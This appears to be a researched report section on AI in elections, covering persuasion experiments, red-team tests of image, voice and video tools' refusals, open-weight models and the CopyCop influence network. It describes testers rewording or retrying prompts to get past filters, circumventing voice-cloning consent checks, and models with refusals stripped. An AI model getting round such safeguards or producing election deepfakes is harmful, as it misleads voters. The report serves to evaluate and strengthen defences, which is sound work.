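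Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on customization but not on interaction. The difference may partly arise because the interactive messages in the American study encouraged people to think an issue through, while the most persuasive British conversations gave people a large number of facts.

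In newer experiments, AI has been more persuasive than highly skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI's average.

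The AI's advantage was speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as debaters who had spent about eight hours training against it. A campaign can't hire thousands of debating champions, so even an AI that only matched them would let it hold conversations of that quality with many more voters.

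### Changing votes for a candidate

Opinions about policy are easier to change than votes. Lin and colleagues tested candidate preference directly in experiments published in Nature in December 2025. Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the American experiment in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues had told the model to be respectful and stick to facts.

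One of the researchers told Science in Poland, in *AI chatbots can sway voters more traditional political ads*, that in conversations about policy the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward him. Conversations about the candidates' personalities had less effect. About a third of the overall shift remained a month later.

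These are points on a 0-to-100 scale of preference, so a four-point shift does not mean that four voters in a hundred switched sides. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. This makes the results hard to compare with the effects of advertising. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice, which is a different quantity. The chatbot researchers estimate that their bots had roughly four times the effect of traditional ads in 2016 and 2020. The chatbots' advantage is probably real, but the comparison is between people who had a whole conversation and people who saw an ad. David Rand, another of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect," though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads.

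Effects elsewhere were much larger. In experiments before the 2025 national elections in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100), chatbots moved ratings by about ten points on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. An experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs also found double-digit shifts. The most likely reason is that Americans had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics, and firmer ones than Canadians or Poles had about their own candidates. If so, a chatbot would change voters' opinions more in a primary or a county referendum than in a presidential race.

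Across countries and models, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even though they were instructed to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the difference reflects imbalances in the information encoded in the models, in which case a company could not fix it just by telling a model to be truthful.

Chatbots can also create false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments that measured participants' belief in a conspiracy theory before a conversation with a chatbot, right after it, and again once the researchers had told them the truth. A covert campaign would leave out that last step, which protects participants in a study.

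### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI made the content, as some laws now require (a later section covers them), doesn't seem to make text less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

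The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it changed the effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label. The margin of error was about two points, so the label could have removed at most around a fifth of the effect. The AI label may have reduced the effect by a point compared with the human label, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only older participants reacted noticeably worse to the AI label than to the human label.

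This result may not apply to deepfakes. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, and the quality of an argument about student-athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. A label on a deepfake is much more informative because it tells viewers that the event shown never took place. The label in the experiment also described the AI as an expert, which few campaigns would do, and most people had not thought much about the policies.

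Labels on video ads do affect viewers' opinions, though they may hurt the wrong candidate. In a study of attack ads that Scott Brennen discussed in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates research shows* (2024), people rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label, but rated the attacker lower when it had one. Brennen said this finding surprised him most. The label's wording also mattered, as viewers who saw the one Michigan requires tended to assume that someone had edited the video and did not think of AI.

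A penalty for the attacker gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off, even if it seems to be what a disclosure law should achieve. It can also hurt honest ads. The AAPC's foundation found that an AI disclaimer made viewers more mistrustful of an ad even when the ad contained no AI content, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Consultants have an interest in that conclusion because they have to add the disclaimers. But it is consistent with Brennen's finding, and both suggest that viewers treat an AI label as a mark against the sponsor rather than as information about which parts of the ad are real.

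Warning people about a chatbot's purpose may work better than naming its author. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants read a general warning before talking to a model that was trying to change their views. In one experiment, others were also told what that particular model was trying to do. The warnings offered some protection. But voters need to see a warning before they talk to the chatbot, and people who run a covert chatbot have no reason to provide one.

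### From a survey to a campaign

There are strong reasons to expect smaller effects in a real election, and the most important is that voters would give the material less attention. Participants in these experiments had agreed to read, watch or chat, usually for money, and most voters will not spend nine minutes debating housing policy with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck. If one voter in 50 had a conversation that moved them four points, the average across the electorate would move by less than a tenth of a point. An ordinary television ad that almost everyone saw could easily move the average more.

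The persuasive effect also faded, with more than half of it gone after a month in both of the large chatbot studies. Participants heard only one side, whereas voters in a contested race hear both. If two campaigns used equally good chatbots, much of what each gained would cancel out, and the side that reached more people would have the advantage.

People may also tell a researcher that they have changed their minds without meaning it. The project that ran the debaters' rematch partly addressed this problem by later measuring behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and found that AI was more than three times as effective at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. A donation costs the giver money, unlike a stated opinion, but giving to a children's charity is very different from voting for a different party.

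Other features of the experiments make the effects look too small. Most participants saw a fake once, but outside an experiment, people may see the same fake repeatedly from sources that appear independent. Repeated exposure to messages from a familiar person can have a large effect. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment, without AI, during the 2024 campaign. The researchers encouraged young American adults to follow video creators, and offered some of them money for doing well in nine biweekly quizzes on the creators' posts. Those with the quiz incentive who followed progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged, and their policy views moved to the left. An AI persona that built a following in the same way might have a similar influence, though nobody has shown this.

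Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. If warnings reduce persuasion, a chatbot that posed as a neighbor might persuade more effectively than the chatbots in the experiments. Campaigns are also improving. After the midterms, Republican strategists told Javaid that they were still learning how to use AI in ads and had a lot left to try.

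The biggest gap in the evidence concerns false information about voting itself. These experiments measured what people believed and whom they preferred, but the New Hampshire robocall was meant to keep people who already supported Joe Biden from voting, and it could have done so without changing anyone's opinion. A proper test would require sending such a message to real voters before an election, which no ethics board should approve.

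## Tests of whether hosted AI tools refuse election requests

In the best-known test of the 2024 campaign, two leading image generators refused every request for a fake photograph of a presidential candidate but made convincing pictures of election fraud that never happened. Outside testers found a similar gap in 2025 and 2026. For text, the strongest results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, which refused nearly every harmful election request. All these scores are easy to misread, because users can try again after a refusal and a tool that also refuses honest requests can still get a perfect score.

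### Fake photographs in 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of social media and AI companies, published its test in March 2024. CCDH (2024) wrote 40 prompts about the US presidential election. Half asked for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, such as Trump sitting sadly in a jail cell. The other half asked for scenes that could pass as evidence of fraud or voter intimidation, such as boxes of ballots in a dumpster. Researchers tried every prompt on four tools, for 160 test runs.

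Testers started each run with the plain prompt, then reworded it to try to get past the tool's safeguards. A run counted as a failure if either the plain or the reworded prompt produced an image that matched the request and that at least two of the three reviewers considered realistic and capable of misleading people.

| Tool | Failures on candidate prompts | Failures on voting prompts | All failures |
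|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft's Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| All four | 24% | 59% | 41% |

(The 30% and 24% figures follow from the others.)

The gap probably exists because a filter can detect a famous name or face, and a picture of ballots in a dumpster contains neither. The picture becomes disinformation when someone posts it with a false caption, but an editor might want the same picture to illustrate an article about ballot security. CCDH faulted three of the companies for not enforcing their rules on election disinformation, but also observed that the voting images did not appear to break those rules.

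The failure rate also doesn't measure how often a tool refuses. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, and it scored fairly well only because many of its pictures had obvious errors. Image generators have improved a lot since then, so a tool that refused as rarely today would do much worse. ChatGPT Plus, by contrast, produced only two images from the plain prompts, neither photorealistic, so all 11 of its failures came from reworded prompts. A user who kept rewording could have got a convincing picture for more than half of the voting prompts.

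Twenty candidate prompts is also a small sample. A tool that let through one such request in ten would have a 12% chance of blocking all 20.

### How refusals changed from week to week

A single test shows only what a tool did at the time. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) instead sent the same 400 prompts to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI every week from August 4 to November 30, 2024, through the companies' interfaces for software developers. The prompts came from 200 headlines about eight politicians, taken from both reliable and unreliable news sites. A language model turned each headline into a request for a photograph, then reworded the request to make a second prompt.

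OpenAI blocked 17% of its 7,200 requests, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none. OpenAI's weekly rate mostly stayed between 15% and 20%, but Stability AI blocked almost nothing until about two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to about 64%, and to 96% for the people on the presidential tickets. This stricter blocking ended two weeks after the vote, and the researchers saw no clear change in the company's policy that would explain it. Someone testing Stability AI in mid-October would therefore have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its protection for candidates from someone testing it a week later.

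OpenAI's 17% refusal rate greatly understates how much it restricted. Its system automatically rewrote the prompts it did not block, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. A request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for an unnamed "Caucasian male politician," so the user got a picture but not a deepfake of Walz. A test that counts only refusals would miss both this rewriting and OpenAI's 2026 switch to cartoons for some election scenes.

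OpenAI estimated that in the month before Election Day 2024, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 user requests for images of Trump, Biden, Walz, Kamala Harris and JD Vance, or about 8,000 a day. One person may have made many of these requests. Some of the pictures would have been jokes, and some users presumably got what they wanted from another tool. OpenAI did not say how many requests got through, so the refusal rate can't be calculated.

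Midjourney's 2024 block on pictures of Biden and Trump seems to have been much weaker. Greene and colleagues cite a second 2024 CCDH report, on Midjourney alone, in which researchers got misleading images of the two men in about half of their tests.

### Cloned voices

CCDH's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (May 2024) tested whether six popular voice-cloning tools, chosen by web traffic, would imitate eight politicians from the United States, Britain and the European Union. Each politician's cloned voice was to make five false statements. In one, the politician tells people not to vote because of bomb threats at polling stations. In others, the politician admits to lying, election fraud or another crime. A tool failed a test if it produced a convincing recording that was recognizably in the politician's voice.

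Of the 240 tests, 193 (80%) produced a convincing fake and 22 produced an unconvincing one. ElevenLabs blocked the other 25, and no other tool blocked any. It stopped every recording of Biden, Trump, Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, but none of Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen or Thierry Breton, because its list of protected politicians was too short. Biden was on the list by the time of the tests, four months after the New Hampshire robocall.

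Speechify and PlayHT each produced a convincing fake in all 40 tests. Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required a recording of a specific statement as proof of consent, but the researchers got around this in most tests. Only ElevenLabs and Veed had written rules specifically against using their tools to influence elections, and Veed still produced 27 convincing fakes.

### Faces and false events in 2025

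By late 2025 the largest developers had relaxed their rules on depicting politicians. That October, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok depicted all fifteen and Meta AI refused only the singer Taylor Swift. ChatGPT depicted about half, including Vance, Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. OpenAI's video app Sora refused to show anyone who had not opted in, though the detection company Reality Defender made deepfakes with it within a day of its release.

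Grok and Meta AI both generated images of Zohran Mamdani shortly before he was elected mayor, but the images didn't look like him. They were unconvincing only because the models had not learned his face well, which a newer model could easily do.

Attending a protest does not discredit anyone, so the Tow Center tested whether the tools blocked people's likenesses, not whether they would refuse to make something deceptive. The test covered only one scene, and Grok might have refused a more damaging one. With only fifteen people, a small difference between two tools could be due to chance, but the difference between Grok and Sora was far too large for that.

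Sora was much less strict about events that did not involve a famous person. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) describe a test that NewsGuard ran on October 14, two weeks after OpenAI launched Sora 2. Analysts took the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, skipping six that centered on named officials because Sora's policy was to refuse those. They entered each claim as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, tried up to two other wordings.

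Sora made videos for 11 of the 20 claims on the first try and for 16 by the end. Five of the claims had originated in Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five. Three of these were about fraud in Moldova's September 2025 election, and one of the videos showed an election official destroying pro-Russian ballots. Each video took less than five minutes to make. Sora refused the other four claims, two of which were medical, one about the National Guard pepper-spraying protesters, and one that Israel had staged an attack on a British synagogue. The analysts could not tell why it refused these and not the others.

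CCDH had found the same gap in another OpenAI tool a year and a half earlier. OpenAI told NewsGuard that the videos appeared to violate its policies and that it acts when it detects misuse. So unlike the voting images in CCDH's test, the videos clearly broke a rule, yet the filters let most of them through. One reason may be that the claims were at most three weeks old, which makes them harder for a filter to recognize as false than an old myth.

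### Tests during the 2026 midterms

In August 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published a brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. Lawrence Norden, one of its authors, discussed it with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. According to AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*, the Brennan Center found that major chatbots rejected false claims about elections, while image generators from the same companies made fake evidence for those claims on request. OpenAI's switch to cartoons in October is aimed at this kind of picture, but it came after the brief, so the Brennan Center's results don't show whether it works.

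Another test that month supports the finding about chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard and found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back on falsehoods spread by foreign states. The AI summaries above search results also pushed back most of the time, but did worse than the chatbots. Chatbots were less likely than ordinary search links to expose users to false information uncritically.

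A chatbot may do better than an image generator because a question about a false claim gives it something to correct, while a request for a picture of a man smashing a ballot box contains no claim. Correcting a falsehood for a curious voter is also an easier test than refusing to write one for a propagandist, and a chatbot that reliably passes the first may fail the second.

NPR also tried to get five chatbots to say whom to vote for. When pushed, four of them produced lists of candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which adds that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings. This also tested refusal, but the user wanted advice and was not trying to deceive other people.

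Most other tests in the autumn of 2026 measured whether chatbots answered voters' questions correctly. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports the largest, a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. Researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of these answers that were outdated or wrong was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

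Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. The version tested can also affect refusals, since a company can add filters to its app that are missing from the developer interface.

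The Washington Post had six chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides, including a nonexistent Missouri Senate race. In 48% of cases, the chatbot did not give the address's congressional district.

These errors show that a company can do well at stopping misuse and still mislead voters by accident. Claude had the worst record on voting questions in the October sample, although Anthropic's results on refusing harmful requests are the best that any developer has published in the tests described here. The errors are not evidence of whether a chatbot would refuse to write disinformation.

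### Anthropic's tests of its own models

In April 2026, Anthropic reported testing two Claude models on 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, which the models were supposed to refuse. The other half were legitimate requests, such as for campaign content or material to encourage voting, which they were supposed to help with. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%).

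Opus 4.7's perfect score on the 300 harmful requests doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%, because a model that wrongly helped with 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors. The rate could be higher for requests unlike those in the test. Anthropic also wrote the prompts and judged the answers itself, whereas CCDH was looking for failures.

The models did somewhat worse in simulated influence operations, where the user worked toward the goal over several messages, following the steps a real operator might take. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. This test is harder, probably because each step can look innocent. For example, a request for ten short biographies of Ohio voters is alarming only if the model connects it to the next request, for posts in their names. Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions when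 it releases a model, so the rates in actual use may be better.

Anthropic also tested, for the first time, whether a model could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without a person prompting each step. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic then removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, and two of them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

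These two results together are more informative than a refusal rate alone, because refusals prevent very little when a model could not do the task anyway. Here the models could do much of the work, so refusing made a real difference. This also means that an open-weight model with similar abilities could not be relied on to provide the same protection.

None of these tests covers OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging. The ban would be difficult to test one prompt at a time, because a request for a single campaign email may be acceptable. A tester would have to ask for hundreds of tailored emails, perhaps over several days, and see whether OpenAI blocked the account.

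### What happens when a user tries again

A refusal rate describes a single attempt, but a user can try many times. If a tool refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and one refusal doesn't change the chance of the next, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds is therefore about 65%.

| Refusal rate for each try | Chance that at least one of 10 tries gets through | Chance that at least one of 100 tries gets through |
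|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 94% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

Raising the refusal rate from 90% to 99% barely changes the experience of someone who asks once, but it cuts the chance that someone who asks ten times succeeds at least once from 65% to 10%. One success is enough for a user who wants a single deepfake, whereas even a 90% refusal rate would make generating thousands of fake comments slow and conspicuous.

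In practice, refusals are seldom independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can be very wrong. In the voice test, ElevenLabs blocked 25 of 40 recordings, or 62.5%. If those blocks had been independent, a user making ten tries at any politician's voice would have had a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. But the block rate depended on the politician. ElevenLabs blocked all five recordings of Biden and would presumably have blocked the next five too, while a user who wanted Macron's voice needed only one try.

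Other controls are much closer to chance. Invideo AI at first refused to make two of the politicians announce bomb threats, then complied when the researchers entered the same prompt again. OpenAI's image filter in 2024 fell between these extremes. When it blocked at least one of the two wordings in a pair of prompts, it blocked both only 25% of the time, based on Greene and colleagues' figures. (They describe the 25% a little differently, but their other agreement rates fit only this reading.) The other wording of a blocked prompt therefore got through about 60% of the time, compared with 83% if the filter had judged each wording independently. Stability AI was far more consistent and blocked both wordings in 96% of such pairs.

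NewsGuard's test of Sora is too small to prove much, but its results fit the same pattern. Sora refused nine of the 20 claims (45%) on the first try. If every try had independently had a 45% chance of refusal, about two claims would have been refused all three times, but four were. Tools refuse some requests more reliably than others, so a request that has been refused once is more likely than the average request to be refused again.

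Users can learn from a refusal and reword their request, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. But a company can also watch for repeated attempts, as Midjourney did in 2024, and close the account. Tests seldom capture either effect, because researchers usually record the result of each prompt, not what would happen to a customer who kept trying for a week.

Companies also change their filters. NewsGuard used a reworded request to get a video resembling Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on October 10, 2025, but the same request failed on several accounts on October 15 and 16. Published failure rates therefore go out of date quickly, sometimes because a company has fixed the problem the testers found.

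### Refusing too much

A tool that refused every request would get a perfect score on the CCDH and NewsGuard tests, even though it would be useless. Anthropic's test is better because it includes a legitimate request for every harmful one and penalizes both complying with harmful requests and refusing legitimate ones. Reporting a separate score for each type of request would improve it further, since the combined 99.8% doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.6 complied with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one.

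Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the developer's rules. Refusing to write a batch of honest fundraising emails would be correct for ChatGPT and a mistake for Claude, but both refusals would count the same in a ranking of tools by refusal rate.

The prompts in Greene and colleagues' study came from news headlines, and many described ordinary events such as a speech at a party dinner. Stability AI blocked only two of them in every week of the study. One came from a New York Post story about a Pennsylvania Democrat who accused Governor Josh Shapiro of sexism and covering up sexual harassment. A realistic fake photograph of that could mislead people, but the accusation was real news, so blocking the prompt also blocks illustrations of legitimate criticism.

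False refusals matter more when harmful requests are rare, and on Claude they seem to be very rare. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% of US conversations were specifically about elections or voting, and requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002%, or roughly one violation for every 250 election conversations. If Claude wrongly refused 1% of the legitimate ones, it would turn away two or three honest users for each harmful request. The 0.002% figure is rough because it would amount to only about five conversations in the whole sample, and Anthropic can count only the violations it recognizes. But even if the true number were several times higher, honest users would still far outnumber those making harmful requests.

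Innovating for the Public Good asked the seven tools the same voting questions in English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. The figures don't separate deliberate refusals from technical faults.

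## Open-weight models and covert influence operations

A developer's refusal doesn't stop someone who can use another tool, and the developer of an open-weight model can't refuse requests from people who run it on their own computers. At least one Russian influence operation very likely switched to such a model to write its articles after having trouble with Western AI services. The AI-written articles spread little on social media, though, and most of the operation's successful stories were invented by people.

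### What a private computer can run

To run a model locally, a user downloads its weights (the trained parameters) and loads them into memory. A graphics card does the arithmetic far faster than an ordinary processor, so the card's memory is usually the main limit. Each parameter typically takes up two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes (GB). Storing the parameters less precisely, at half a byte each, cuts that to 4 GB with some loss of quality. The best gaming cards of recent years have 24 or 32 GB.

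| Medium | Open-weight model | Parameters | Weights at two bytes each | Weights at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 3, small version (2024) | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Text | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |
| Image | FLUX.2 [dev] (2025) | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Video | Wan 2.1, small version (2025) | 1.3 billion | 2.6 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Voice | Chatterbox (2025) | 0.5 billion | 1 GB | 0.3 GB |

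These sizes come from simple multiplication, and a working system needs more memory. For example, an image or video model relies on a second network to interpret the prompt, so the small version of Wan takes about 8 GB in use. Lowering precision also saves less memory in practice than the calculation suggests. One lower-precision version of FLUX.2 [dev] cuts memory needs by roughly 40%, according to Particle.news' *Black Forest Labs Debuts FLUX.2, Advanced Image Models With Open Weights*, although halving the size of every parameter should save 50%.

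Generation speed varies more between media than memory requirements do. On a good gaming card, an 8-billion-parameter text model writes faster than most people read, and a voice model produces a short recording in seconds. A picture takes from a few seconds to a minute or two. Video is much slower. The small version of Wan needs about four minutes on a top gaming card to make five seconds of low-resolution video. Once someone owns the card, another attempt takes only time and a little electricity, so they can make a hundred pictures and keep the best one.

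### How far open models trail hosted ones

By late 2026 the best open-weight text models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best hosted ones. These open models are far too large for a gaming card. DeepSeek-V3, already an old model, would fill the memory of more than ten of the best gaming cards even at half a byte per parameter. A government can easily buy or rent that hardware, but a lone supporter with a gaming PC has to use a smaller model, which is further behind the best hosted ones.

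For much political content, the gap between open-weight and hosted models doesn't matter, because the content is easy to produce. Hosted models could rewrite a news article with a partisan slant in 2023. Skill should matter more in argument, but even there Hackenburg and colleagues got a small Llama model to match an older version of GPT-4o, though a hosted model chose among the Llama model's replies.

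Open-weight image models probably lag only slightly behind hosted ones at generating a single realistic scene. Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the Flux models, lets people download FLUX.2 [dev], which belongs to the same family as its hosted versions, so people who run it themselves have much of the same technology. The hosted versions are presumably somewhat better, since the company needs to give customers a reason to pay.

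Someone cloning a voice for political deception would probably gain little from using a hosted tool instead of an open model. The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 used a commercial voice and reached voters over a phone line, which hides flaws. Open models have had almost three years since then to reach that standard, and they are small enough to run on modest hardware.

Hosted tools probably lead most clearly in video, where length, resolution and synchronized speech all require more computing. NewsGuard's analysts got each of their false news videos from OpenAI's Sora in under five minutes, about as long as the small version of Wan takes to make a short silent clip. Larger open video models do better but need more memory and time. A block on video therefore hinders a determined user more than a block on text does.

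### Why the controls stay behind

Filters, usage logs and account bans all operate on the provider's server, so none of them comes with the weights. A developer can supply a filter separately, as Black Forest Labs (2026) does for its open-weight models. Its license requires people to use the filter, whereas the company runs the filters itself on its hosted services. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that such filters are often ineffective on a private computer because the user can leave them out.

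Black Forest Labs also tries to suppress certain concepts in the trained model, to stop people from making sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. Like safety training, this suppression remains in the weights when someone downloads them, but further training can undo it. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that developers of open models will find it difficult to prevent deepfakes completely. Most users don't need to know how to retrain a model, because other people publish copies of popular models with the refusals largely removed.

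When a hosted provider fails to refuse a harmful request, it still has usage logs that can later lead investigators to an influence operation. The developer of an open-weight model has no such logs when someone runs the model on their own computer.

### Sites that share models of real people

Several websites let people share image models and add-ons. An add-on is a small file that adjusts a much larger model, for example so that it can draw a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues found that creating one can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Almost all candidates for office have that many pictures of themselves online.

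Researchers counted almost 35,000 downloadable models and add-ons that imitated identifiable people, most of them on the site Civitai. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. The people imitated ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The count relied on names, tags and descriptions. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how good the likenesses were.

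Few of these files seem to have been related to elections. Of 2,000 examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and many had descriptions that suggested sexual use, which the sites' rules prohibited. The main political danger may therefore be sexual deepfakes of female candidates. But the same kind of file could also help people make images of minor politicians, whom general image models often can't depict accurately. In 2025 Grok and Meta AI produced images of Zohran Mamdani that didn't resemble him, and an add-on trained on his photographs would presumably have fixed that.

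People commission reusable tools as well as pictures. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) analyzed the bounties on Civitai, which are rewards that users offer for custom work. Most were for add-ons, including ones for generating pictures of specific real people. A customer who buys an add-on can make any number of pictures with it and pass the file to others.

Civitai removed its models of real people in May 2025, and some of the activity may have moved elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of how people make sexual deepfakes, found that posts sharing such tools on the message board 4chan rose briefly that July and August. The two-month delay makes the connection uncertain, and the study describes displacement only as a possibility. Three-quarters of the requests for resources on the board were for tools that people could use to make images independently.

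In *Monet*, a broader count made a year after the ban, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models whose descriptions advertised a use that the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting each version and copy separately. Most were for sexual content, 935 offered a real person's likeness, and only 20 were for political misinformation.

The counts of real-person models before and after the ban, 35,000 and 935, are not directly comparable because the two studies used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues counted every model with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for about ten keywords in each category and kept only what clearly advertised a prohibited use. Some of the drop is surely real, because Civitai hosted most of the earlier models and took them down, but it is impossible to tell from these two studies how much.

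The figure of 20 is also a poor measure of political risk. Tests in 2024 showed that ordinary hosted tools could make a picture of ballots in a dumpster, so people who want to fake an election scene have little reason to look for a model file labeled as political misinformation. Anyone sharing a model for that purpose also has good reason to avoid the label.

A model file removed from one site often remains available elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that 41% of the models they collected had copies on other sites. About 12% were still available through an archive that publishes no content policy after the original site had banned them. The day after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, a large number of models appeared in the archive. These percentages cover every kind of prohibited model, so the share for real people's likenesses could be higher or lower. A ban still makes a file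 harder for casual users to find, since they may not know that the archive exists.

### CopyCop's move to its own server

CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news websites, also known as Storm-1516. Recorded Future, the security company that named it CopyCop, believes that John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Moscow, very likely runs the websites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Dougan has denied working with the Russian government.

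The network first used hosted AI. One of its sites, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet and at first copied articles almost word for word from a few partisan sources. On September 20, 2023, the wording of its articles suddenly became original, and one article carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. In *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used this date to measure what AI changed.

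The researchers examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared the new rate with the busier period before that to avoid overstating the increase. The true effect of AI is still uncertain, because other things may have changed at the same time. The site also covered a wider range of topics. It no longer needed sources that already shared its opinions, since a model could rewrite an ordinary Fox News report to make it hostile to Ukraine. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

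By March 2024 the wider network had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting those on DC Weekly. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) found many signs that the text came from OpenAI's models. More than 90 articles on one site mistakenly included the instructions given to the model, which were to rewrite a French article with a conservative slant against President Emmanuel Macron's policies.

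In October 2024, The Washington Post reported on more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. According to the Post, Dougan's sites began having difficulty accessing Western AI systems that spring, and he asked for money to build a server that would generate content without them. A GRU officer provided some of the funding, and the server started operating that summer. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the GRU also helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server.

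This machine could plausibly run in an apartment. In early 2024, the network had 12 sites, and each appeared to post automatically once an hour. That is 288 articles a day, or one every five minutes. A small text model on a single gaming card could write articles faster than that.

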